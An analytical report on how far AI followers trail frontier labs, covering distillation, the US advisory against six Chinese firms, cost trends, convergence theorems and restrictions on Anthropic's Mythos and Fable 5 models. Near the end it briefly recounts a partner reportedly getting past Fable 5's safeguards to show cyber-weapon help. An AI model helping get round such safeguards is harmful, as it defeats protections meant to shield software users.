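Kaplan's charts include three models, from August, September and November 2026, that Anthropic has not released. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model is well ahead of Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's own measure of overall capability. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published a similar chart that included an unreleased OpenAI model from November. Other companies also have unreleased models, and the practice predates these charts. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the first half of the year.

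Public comparisons date a model from its release, so they miss the time between training and release. Cloutier and colleagues put that delay at 218 days for GPT-4. They estimate 114 days for Mythos, assuming it finished training in mid-February and counting up to the release of Fable 5. If the leader waits 114 days and a follower waits 30, the leader is almost three months further ahead in finished models than the release dates suggest. A measured lag of 4.4 months would then be an actual lag of about seven months. Some of the delay goes into making the model safe and usable, though, and followers have unreleased models of their own.

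If the hidden lead stays the same length, the gap is larger than it looks but isn't growing. The two delays are too few to show a trend, and the later one is shorter. Anthropic's pause on general releases of new frontier models, announced in November, could lengthen the delay again. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI and how companies divide their computing power. If other developers follow it, outsiders may get a better view of progress inside the labs.

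A leader that keeps its best model for its own researchers also gives up sales that would help pay for the next one, unless it can charge selected customers enough to make up for the lost revenue. The faster rivals catch up with its public models, the more those lost sales matter.

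## How followers keep up

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was only about seven months behind the frontier on the ECI when it came out in June 2026. A developer with much less computing power can stay close by inventing better methods than the leaders, copying the leaders' methods, or training its models on the leaders' outputs. Epoch AI stresses that these approaches let a follower catch up only if they help it more than they help the leader.

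A simple formula shows how much copying has to achieve. Suppose the leader has R times the follower's computing power, copying cuts the computation the follower needs by a factor of s, and both sides' effective compute grows g-fold a year. Then

lag in years = ln(R / s) / ln(g)

Suppose, for illustration, that R = 10 and g = 12 (three times the computing power and four times the efficiency every year). Without copying, the follower trails by 11 months. If copying cuts the computation it needs by a factor of three, it trails by just under six months, and if by a factor of five, by just over three months. An actual lag of four to seven months is therefore consistent with copying that cuts the computation needed by a factor of 2.3 to 4.4. A different growth rate would give a different range, but a saving of this size is at least plausible.

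### How a student model learns from a teacher

Most of that saving probably comes from distillation. A developer sends questions to a stronger "teacher" model and saves the answers. It filters out the bad ones, for instance by checking a mathematical result or running a program. It then trains its own "student" model to predict the remaining answers token by token. For each token in those answers, the training software computes a penalty of −ln(q), where q is the probability the student assigned to that token. The penalty is 2.3 if q is 10 percent and 0.1 if q is 90 percent. The software adjusts the student's weights to lower the total penalty.

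In distillation as originally defined, a student model learns from the probabilities a teacher model assigns to every possible next token. Customers of a closed model usually see only the text it outputs, which contains less information. Anyone with an open-weight model can compute all its probabilities, so a student can learn more per token from that model than from an equally good closed one.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. In one example from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, used a smaller OpenAI model to translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method was attractive because the answer to one expensive query could be used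 repeatedly.

Distillation needs little data by the standards of AI training. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples, or about 4 billion tokens, to distil its R1 model into smaller ones. At six operations per weight per token, training a smaller model with 32 billion weights on that data takes about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, not counting those Alibaba had already used to train its base model. That is about a five-thousandth of the 4 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch AI estimates it took to train R1. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. At the $11.25 per million tokens that BCG gives for GPT-5.5, that many would cost about $1.1 million.

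### What transfers well and badly

Epoch AI compares R1 with the models DeepSeek distilled from it. The scores are percentages, and the sizes include only the weights a model uses for each token.

| Model | Size (billions) | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier competition problems) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
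| Student, 32B | 32 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student, 14B | 14 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student, 7B | 7 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The 7B student model nearly matches R1 on MATH but trails it by 22 points in science and 24 in harder mathematics. Looking only at MATH would therefore make distillation seem like a way to get a frontier model at almost no cost. The smallest student's science score is not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

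Broad knowledge transfers less well than practised skills, because a small model has less room to store it. OpenAI's "mini" models, for example, are often worse at recalling facts than its larger ones. Training on a narrow set of answers can also raise benchmark scores more than general ability, which may partly explain why second-tier models do worse on unfamiliar tests.

Reasoning is harder to copy than answers. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, who analysed more than 60 papers on the Chinese military's use of American models, made this point to Reuters, TechRadar reports. In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's saved answers. These show paths that worked for the teacher, but the student also has to learn to recover from its own mistakes. Developers teach this through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the training process strengthens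 whatever led to success. Distillation doesn't provide the computing power or the large supply of tasks with checkable results that reinforcement learning requires.

Epoch AI guesses, from limited evidence, that distillation cuts the computation needed for broad ability several-fold, but probably not tenfold. One of its better examples is Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training.

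A model trained only to imitate another is unlikely to surpass it. A follower could go further by combining the strengths of several models and adding its own reinforcement learning. But to stay ahead, it would have to keep finding better methods than the leader instead of copying.

### The accusation against six Chinese companies

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, America's signals intelligence agency, joined the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA in an advisory accusing Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The White House had made a similar accusation in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), but the September advisory was far more specific.

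The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* identifies them as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies allege that DeepSeek has run organised distillation campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024, that Moonshot took millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT for its Kimi models, and that Z.ai had collected billions of tokens of output from Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. They also say that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost excludes what it spent on distillation data. They judge that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying that Beijing directed them.

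None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

Distillation itself is common and legal. The NSA, FBI and CISA accept that it is a legitimate research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using the companies' models to build competing ones. AsiaOne reports that when American officials raised the issue in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts defended distillation as a standard technique. The Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitment.

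China's commerce ministry also accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). Hsiao's *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026) describes prominent American developers launching products built on Chinese open models, which is a different practice from distillation.

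### How much of the catch-up distillation explains

An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. If the official is right, a successful block on distillation would set followers back much further than if the other two are right.

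The public evidence is mostly about how much text the companies collected. Just Security cites Anthropic's allegation that three Chinese developers generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That many exchanges is enough to improve a model noticeably, but the number doesn't show how good the model would have been without them.

Epoch AI's "several-fold" is too vague to settle the matter. On a logarithmic scale, used because the savings multiply, a threefold saving would make up 48 percent of a tenfold disadvantage in computing power, and a fivefold saving 70 percent. The first figure fits the view of the people close to Chinese developers, and the second that of the American official.

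Kimi K3 suggests a smaller role for distillation. The Decoder reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Claude Fable. But Fable 5 came out only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, so its outputs could probably have shaped only the last stages of K3's training, though Moonshot could have used older Claude models earlier. K3's weak cyber results fit the accusation, since Anthropic blocks advanced cyber requests. But K3.1 Pro later matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks, so Moonshot probably developed much of the model's cyber skill without Claude's outputs.

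Both sides have a stake in the answer they give. The case for American restrictions is stronger if copying explains China's progress, and Chinese developers want credit for their own engineering.

### Methods, staff and knowing what works

Followers can also copy how a leader built its model. Researchers publish methods, talk to one another and change employers. Even from a bare announcement, rivals learn that a result is possible. If one idea in ten works, the discoverer tries about ten ideas to find it, while a follower who knows which one worked can put all its effort into that one.

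Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of DeepMind showing it, a small academic team built a similar system from little more than an outline of the design. The team's system scored 80.3 on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 90.2 for AlphaFold 2, and used roughly half the computation. Several developers likewise released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1.

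Still, Epoch AI doubts that such borrowing can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. Followers who know that an idea works have to work out the details themselves, and MiniMax and Z.ai use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs. Leaders also read what followers publish, including DeepSeek's methods for making models cheaper to train and run.

Researchers also move both to and from the leading companies. Some have left OpenAI for Mistral, but many more go from universities to the richest companies. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. Middle powers can gain from people who come home with experience of frontier work, but the movement of researchers seems unlikely to favour them overall.

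### The falling cost of a fixed ability

A follower also benefits from cheaper hardware and better algorithms, even if it copies nothing from a particular rival. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004. That 725-fold drop is far steeper than the average rate, which would give only about a 47-fold drop over 18 months.

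Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the yearly fall at 5- to 10-fold. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds that quality-adjusted prices only about halve each year, and that the price of a completed task has stopped falling because reasoning models use more tokens. Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest way to reach a score, so a single unusually cheap model can lower the price they record, whereas Zhu's index covers the prices of 3,208 models. The 13-fold figure is the better guide for a buyer who needs a fixed level of ability and will switch to whichever model is cheapest. Zhu's per-task figure is more relevant to a buyer who always uses the latest reasoning models.

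Cheaper AI also helps the leaders. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that the threat from open models is smaller than it looks because frontier developers' own models keep getting cheaper at any given level of capability. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of reaching a given score falls fastest, 75-fold a year, just after a model first reaches it. At that pace, the cost of a new ability would fall about fourfold in the four months before an open-weight model matched it. A follower that counted on being cheaper would lose much of its price advantage in that time.

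Small models have also improved. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers often tune small models to particular benchmarks.

Epoch AI had listed no newer measurement by late November 2026, but one forecast is less optimistic. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) expects a single card of the same type to run a model as good as GLM-5.2 in about 18 months. GLM-5.2 was about seven months behind the frontier, so the model on the card would then be about two years behind. If Osman is right, the models that consumer hardware can run are falling further behind, even as the best open-weight models, which need far larger machines, keep up.

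### Competition for the same users

Followers also choose which skills to catch up in. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) describes developers as players in a game who divide their investment among skills to win as many head-to-head comparisons as possible. Diminishing returns favour whoever is behind. If skill grows with the logarithm of one plus investment, as in one of the paper's examples, raising investment from 1 unit to 2 adds 0.41 to skill, while raising it from 9 to 10 adds only 0.10.

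Using data from Arena's user rankings and OpenRouter, Raman and colleagues found that developers improved more in categories where they trailed competitors, though each kept some strengths. The top of the rankings became more crowded. Some of this catching up could be chance, since a score that was low through bad luck tends to rise the next time it is measured. The finding also covers only the skills that users compare.

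A crowded market quickly reduces what a leading model can earn. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) tracked each model's weekly share of revenue on OpenRouter. A typical frontier model lost half its share within 12 weeks of its initial launch period and about 96 percent within a year. Newer models from rival companies took about four fifths of the lost share, and price competition explained almost none of the decline.

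Open-weight models are part of that pressure. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places on OpenRouter by tokens, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But Zhang and colleagues measure revenue, and cheap models earn little per token. Counting the study's four-week launch period, a frontier model has lost half its share about 16 weeks after it first appears, roughly when an open-weight model catches up with it. Other closed models have therefore probably caused much of that loss.

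Leaders can withstand these losses. The market grew so fast that the typical frontier model still on sale after a year earned only 8 percent less than at the start. Large companies with long contracts also probably switch models more slowly than OpenRouter's customers, who can switch unusually easily. The ability that a developer carries into its next models loses only about 40 to 50 percent of its value a year. Leaders therefore have good reason to keep releasing better models, and each one gives followers something new to copy.

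### Why copying preserves a lag

Copying takes time. If a follower spends a month collecting answers from a new model, three months training on them and a few weeks testing the result, it reaches the leader's level about five months after the leader did. By then the frontier, at its recent pace, has risen by about 6 ECI points. A follower that repeats this with each new model stays about five months behind. The formula above leaves out this delay, so even a saving large enough to cancel the leader's advantage in computing power would not bring the lag to zero.

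To get closer, a follower has to shorten the cycle, make its own discoveries, or wait for the leader to slow down. Epoch AI thinks followers are unlikely to out-invent companies with ten times their computing power, though it doesn't rule out a breakthrough.

If leaders release fewer models or block distillation, some channels suffer much more than others.

| Channel | If leaders release less | If leaders block distillation |
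|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Followers lose the newest teachers | Followers fall back on stored answers and open-weight teachers |
| Published methods | Little changes unless leaders also publish less | Nothing changes |
| Staff who move | Becomes more valuable, since staff know about unreleased work | Becomes more valuable |
| Knowing what is possible | Weakens if leaders also hide their results | Nothing changes |
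| Cheaper hardware and algorithms | Little changes | Little changes |

American companies are already trying to block distillation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google coordinate their efforts through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and both houses of Congress are working on legislation, according to Fudan University. The US agencies also suggest that developers subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web points out that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

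Suppose blocking distillation halved the saving from copying, from fourfold to twofold. With the same illustrative numbers as before, the lag would rise from 4.4 months to 7.8 and stay there unless the leaders' advantage in computing power also grew. Blocking distillation alone would therefore set followers back only once. The answers they had already collected from the leaders' models would lose value as the frontier moved on, but they could still learn from one another's open-weight models.

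Such a block would affect developers in middle powers indirectly. If a company such as Mistral follows OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms, the strongest models whose outputs it can freely train on are mostly Chinese open-weight models, so anything that delays those models would also delay Mistral's.

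## Whether the gap closes in the long run

Copying keeps followers a few months behind the leaders but does not close the gap. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025), a paper from a group at MIT, argues that followers will nearly catch up anyway, because each further increase in computing power improves a model by less than the one before. The paper makes this case for an extreme example, a developer that never raises its budget.

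### A developer on a fixed budget

Suppose two developers each spend $1,000 on training a model in the same year. The first keeps spending $1,000 a year, while the second raises its spending about 3.6-fold a year, roughly the rate at which spending on the largest models grew between 2010 and 2022. The first developer still makes progress, because each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation and better algorithms make that computation 2.8 times as effective. Its effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year, compared with 14-fold for the second developer.

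The paper measures performance by loss, which is the penalty −ln(q) for each token, averaged over a large sample of text. Loss falls as effective compute C rises:

L(C) = A × C^(−α) + L₀

L₀ is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. With the paper's value of α, 0.155, doubling effective compute removes about 10 percent of the rest. When one developer's loss is subtracted from the other's, L₀ cancels, and the difference after t years is

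ΔL(t) = A × C₀^(−α) × [a^(−αt) − b^(−αt)]

Here C₀ is the effective compute both developers started with, a is the yearly growth factor of the one on a fixed budget (3.9), and b is the leader's (14).

Both terms in the brackets start at 1, so the difference starts at zero. The leader's term shrinks faster, which opens a gap. But both terms are heading for zero, and once the leader's is nearly there, the leader has little left to gain while the other developer is still improving. The gap peaks when both losses are falling at the same speed, which happens at

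t = ln(ln b / ln a) / (α × ln(b / a))

With the paper's numbers, the difference in loss peaks at 0.20 after 3.3 years, falls to half that by about the ninth year, and is 0.01 after twenty years. At the peak, the leader is spending 70 times as much as the other developer. After ten years, it is spending about 340,000 times as much for less than half the peak advantage. But the timing depends heavily on α. With an older estimate of 0.057, the peak comes after nine or ten years.

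By the paper's estimate, a country that only runs models does better, because the size of model that a fixed sum can run grows about ninefold a year. Eventually the country can afford to run the best model, which closes the gap if the country is allowed to use that model.

The paper's own evidence was mixed. The best models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had come much closer to the best models at any price. But for models of a fixed size, a rough stand-in for a fixed training budget, the gap seemed constant or growing.

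Gundlach and colleagues also calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better. With a 5 percent chance of error, their formula gives about 13 tokens at the peak and about 220 after twenty years. They take the increase as a sign that the models are becoming hard to tell apart. But 220 tokens is only a paragraph or two, and a long task can take millions, so a tiny difference per token could still decide whether the task succeeds.

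### Measures with and without a ceiling

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a follow-up that shares three authors with the first paper, show that the conclusion depends on what one measures. They consider any measure of performance P that changes smoothly with effective compute and never falls as compute rises. They call it "meek" if the gap between two developers always vanishes in the end, however different their growth rates:

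P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0, for all b > a > 1 and all C₀ > 0

They call every other such measure "mighty". Three theorems sort measures into the two groups.

The first theorem is that any measure with a ceiling is meek. Both developers' effective compute grows without limit, so their scores approach the same ceiling and the gap between them shrinks towards zero. This applies to benchmark percentages, and also to loss, which has a floor instead of a ceiling.

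The second theorem covers measures without a ceiling. The gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, or in symbols, if P(C) / ln ln C → 0. (The theorem also requires that the measure's growth relative to ln ln C eventually move in one direction only, which rules out endless alternation between stalls and spurts.)

It takes two logarithms to make the gap constant. The first turns the two developers' compute into t × ln b + ln C₀ and t × ln a + ln C₀. The difference between these keeps growing, but their ratio settles at ln b / ln a, which is 1.93 with the numbers above. The second logarithm turns that constant ratio into a constant difference of 0.66. A measure that grows exactly like ln ln C therefore ends up with a fixed gap. The gap vanishes if the measure grows more slowly than this and keeps widening if it grows faster.

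Very few useful measures could grow as slowly as ln ln C, which rises only from 3.83 to 4.09 when compute (C) rises a millionfold, from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶ operations. In practice, then, whether the gap closes usually depends on whether the measure has a ceiling.

| How the measure grows with compute | Gap in the long run | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Towards a ceiling | Closes | Percentage of questions answered correctly |
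| Like log log C | Settles at a fixed size | The borderline case |
| Like log C | Grows by about the same amount every year | General capability scales |
| Like a power of C | Grows exponentially | Task horizon |

The third row probably includes scales like the ECI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) models capability on such a scale as a linear function of the logarithm of training compute. If that relationship holds, the follower can keep falling behind on the scale even while it catches up on each benchmark the scale combines.

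The third theorem is that the sorting stays the same if compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially. Power-law growth is exponential in the logarithm of time, so the curves end up in the same place but take longer to get there.

### The same two systems on a short task and a long one

Suppose one wrong step ruins a task, and each step goes wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. The chance of completing n steps is then (1 − ε)ⁿ. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) shows that the 50% horizon, the number of steps a system has an even chance of completing, is ln 0.5 / ln(1 − ε), or about 0.69/ε. The table compares two systems, one with twice the other's error rate, before and after both cut their error rates tenfold.

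| Errors per step | Success on a 10-step task | Difference | 50% horizon | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 90.4% and 95.1% | 4.7 points | 69 and 138 steps | 69 steps |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 99.0% and 99.5% | 0.5 points | 693 and 1,386 steps | 693 steps |

The difference between the models almost disappears on the short task, while the difference in horizon grows tenfold. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers. One has to check the AI's code every few hours and wants it to be right within that interval, while the other wants to hand over the longest job possible. The first engineer will soon hardly notice which model wrote the code, but the second will still want the leading model.

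The table understates the follower's disadvantage because it assumes that both systems cut their errors at the same time. If errors fall in proportion to the removable part of the loss, halving them takes about 90 times as much effective compute, and cutting them tenfold takes nearly 3 million times as much. At the growth rates above, the tenfold cut would take the leader less than six years and the developer on a fixed budget almost eleven.

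Actual task horizons have grown much faster than this calculation implies. The calculation has the leader's horizon doubling every 20 months, whereas METR found a doubling time of seven months or less. Reinforcement learning probably explains part of the difference, since pretraining loss does not capture its effects, as Kaplan points out.

### Chess and prizes for first place

In board games, a program's rating rises by roughly the same amount each time its compute doubles. A developer whose compute grows faster therefore keeps pulling ahead in rating, at least until both programs play almost perfectly. But the share of games won against a human can't exceed 100 percent. Leaving out draws, a program rated 800 points above the world champion would win 99 percent of games against the champion, and one rated 1,200 points above would win 99.9 percent. The stronger program would win about ten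 games in eleven against the weaker one, but it is hardly worth paying for just to beat humans, since a cheap phone can already beat any of them.

Rewards sometimes depend only on who comes first. For example, a government might give a contract to whichever model scores highest on a test. A score of 99.99 percent would then win the whole contract over a score of 99.98 percent, and the follower would gain nothing from having almost caught up. The theorems do not cover such rank-based rewards, because the payoff depends on both competitors' compute and jumps when one overtakes the other.

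Luck weakens this effect. If the government tried each model on one short task, both would almost certainly pass, and the government might choose on price. The leader keeps the whole prize only if the contest is precise enough to detect a small advantage. A small advantage can also matter more when there is an opponent. Gundlach and colleagues accept that their argument may fail in conflicts, where each side looks for situations that the other's system handles badly.

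### Do followers share in the progress?

The argument assumes that better algorithms help everyone equally. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It estimates that shared progress made training 7.5 times as efficient between early 2023 and late 2024. That is roughly 3 times a year, close to the 2.8 that Gundlach and colleagues assume.

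At the frontier, however, computing power explained 80 to 90 percent of performance, and Mertens and colleagues expect developers without enough of it to fall behind there. Below the frontier, the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest fixed score on a general-knowledge test fell 50-fold. Both findings fit the theorems, since a fixed standard becomes easier for everyone to reach while the best systems keep improving.

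Secrecy could mean that developers share less of their progress than they did in those years. If algorithms improved only 1.5-fold a year for the follower, whose budget is fixed, and the leader kept its 14-fold growth, the difference in loss would peak at 0.37 instead of 0.20 and take 13 years instead of nine to fall to half its peak. The gap would still close eventually, because cheaper hardware alone would let the follower keep improving.

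Some improvements also help large developers more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the design it replaced. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. In the formula, this advantage acts like faster growth for the leader, so it delays convergence but doesn't prevent it.

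Other evidence suggests that followers could catch up sooner. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from a research institute concerned with AI risk, estimates that the training compute needed to match a given capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, which would close gaps far sooner than a threefold fall. But the estimate includes gains from later stages of training, where followers can learn from the leaders' outputs, so some of these gains may depend on leaders continuing to release good models.

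### Can the leaders keep raising their spending?

In June 2026 the largest cloud companies were on course to invest more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Mantell and Stewart. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that their spending was on track to exceed their cash inflows by the end of 2026. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is slower than the fourfold growth at OpenAI.

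If the leader stopped raising its spending, its effective compute would grow only as fast as the follower's. Gaps on measures with a ceiling would close sooner, and gaps on scales that follow the logarithm of effective compute would stay constant. The difference in task horizon would keep growing, but more slowly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) point out in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that horizons and compute have both grown exponentially since 2019, so a slowdown in one could slow the other.

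### Are errors independent?

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that METR's early results roughly fit a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a human. If that chance is constant, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so a system that completes one-day tasks half the time completes two-day tasks a quarter of the time. By February 2026, Ord had instead accepted a new analysis in which the risk of failure falls as a task proceeds (*Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*).

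*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's data can't settle the matter, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve. Zhao therefore gave a small open-weight model 24-step calculations, both on their own and as the first half of 48-step ones. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 short runs but only 573 of 800 long ones. Sinha and colleagues found that models also made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, although models that reason before answering largely avoided this.

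Dependence between errors changes how fast horizons grow, but it doesn't by itself create a ceiling. If the chance of getting through t steps is e^(−c × t^k), halving c multiplies the horizon by 2^(1/k). The exponent k is below 1 if the risk per step falls as the task goes on, and above 1 if it rises. The horizon grows by a factor of 2 if the risk is constant, 3.2 if k is 0.6, as in the analysis that Ord accepted, and 1.6 if k is 1.5.

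A minimum error rate would limit how long horizons could get. If no system could get below one error in 10,000 steps, no horizon could exceed about 6,900 steps, and followers would eventually catch up in that case too. Horizons would also be limited if models always broke down beyond a certain task length. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found the smooth decline that constant risk predicts in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, but thresholds or sudden collapses in the other eight. Stronger models may collapse only at longer task lengths, in which case the limit isn't permanent.

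### How long the gap could widen first

A gap that must eventually close can still widen for years. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this by comparing a leader with a developer on a fixed budget. Both start at the level of GPT-4 in March 2023. The leader's task horizon doubles every seven months, and the other developer follows the same path at about 55 percent of the speed. The gaps in success rate below are calculated from their formulas for their three example tasks and a 40-hour task added here.

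| Length of task | Largest gap | When it peaks | When it falls below 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 10 points | Early 2025 | Mid-2025 |
| 1 hour | 34 points | Late 2026 | Mid-2030 |
| 4 hours | 47 points | Early 2028 | Late 2032 |
| 40 hours | 66 points | 2030 | 2036 |

The gap eventually closes on tasks of every length, but it grows larger and lasts longer on longer tasks. When the gap on four-hour tasks falls below 10 points, the gap on 40-hour tasks is still 44 points.

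Fogelson and colleagues call their curves stylised estimates, and actual progress already differs from them in two ways. First, the leaders are ahead of the curves, which give the leader a horizon of about eight hours in December 2026, while the best models already handle tasks of about a working week. Second, the followers are doing far better than a developer on a fixed budget would. That developer's lag grows by more than five months a year and would now be about 20 months, but the best open-weight models trail by roughly four months on the ECI. Companies such as Moonshot raise their budgets and copy what they can, so the fixed budget better describes a government that trains a national model on the same grant every year and copies nothing from others.

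If the second tier stayed four months behind on the same curves, the gap would never exceed 9 points, whatever the task's length. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, as they have recently, the gap could reach 16 points. For a middle power that relies on open-weight models, keeping the lag short therefore matters much more over the next decade than eventual convergence.

Data on loss don't show that the gap has peaked either. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a summary of the original argument, suggests that the most expensive models may already have had their biggest advantage. In the formula, the leader's loss falls more slowly every year. But Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss on a sample of its own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.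 If rivals have not sped up as much, the gap in loss is widening again.

Fogelson and colleagues also conclude from the theorems that limiting a rival country's computing power only delays it on measures with a ceiling, but can preserve a lead over it on measures without one. By their curves, though, a delay on long tasks could last beyond 2030, long enough to matter for most decisions governments are making now.

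## How governments and companies restrict access to the best models

Until April 2026, companies in France and Japan could rent the best American systems much as American companies did. A gap in capability becomes a gap in access when a developer or government can withhold a model and has a reason to. They can withhold closed models, and Claude Mythos Preview gave them a reason to because it was far better than earlier models at finding and exploiting software flaws.

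### From Mythos to the June order

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not offer it to the public. In *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic describes its plan to give the defenders of critical software a head start over attackers. About 50 organisations got access, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. By early June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

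In the spring, ORF Middle East found no non-US companies among the publicly announced members. Germany's central bank called for European access, and India's finance minister held an emergency meeting with the country's central bank and payments authority. A Singaporean minister told parliament that the government had no direct access to Mythos and should not expect early access to every frontier model. But the Swiss financial regulator warned that releasing such models widely and without controls would be a systemic risk.

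Countries without access still got some protection. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, every user of the software can install the fix. These fixes don't protect programs that a foreign bank or ministry wrote for itself, which only someone with access to both the code and a strong model can check.

Within weeks Anthropic proposed expanding the group to 120 organisations. The White House blocked the plan, citing national security and a shortage of computing power. On 2 June, after further work with the US government, Anthropic announced about 150 new members based in more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The announcement doesn't say that any foreign government received the model, but Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues write that some did.

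A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Mythos 5 went to vetted partners, and Fable 5, which added safeguards that block risky requests, went on general sale. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that a government letter received on 12 June barred every foreign national from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, three days after their release. Its older models stayed available.

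The government and Anthropic disagree about what prompted the order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) takes the government's version from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. In his telling, a trusted partner (reportedly Amazon) got past Fable's safeguards and showed that the model could help make a working cyber weapon. He says Anthropic then refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic says the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that GPT-5.5 could also find. If Anthropic is right, the order did little for security, because anyone could still use GPT-5.5.

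On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that there were over 100 of them, including federal agencies. On the same day OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models for a small group only. *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the government requested this limit and received the participants' names, and that such a process should not become the long-term default. The Stack cites a Bloomberg report that there were 20 participants.

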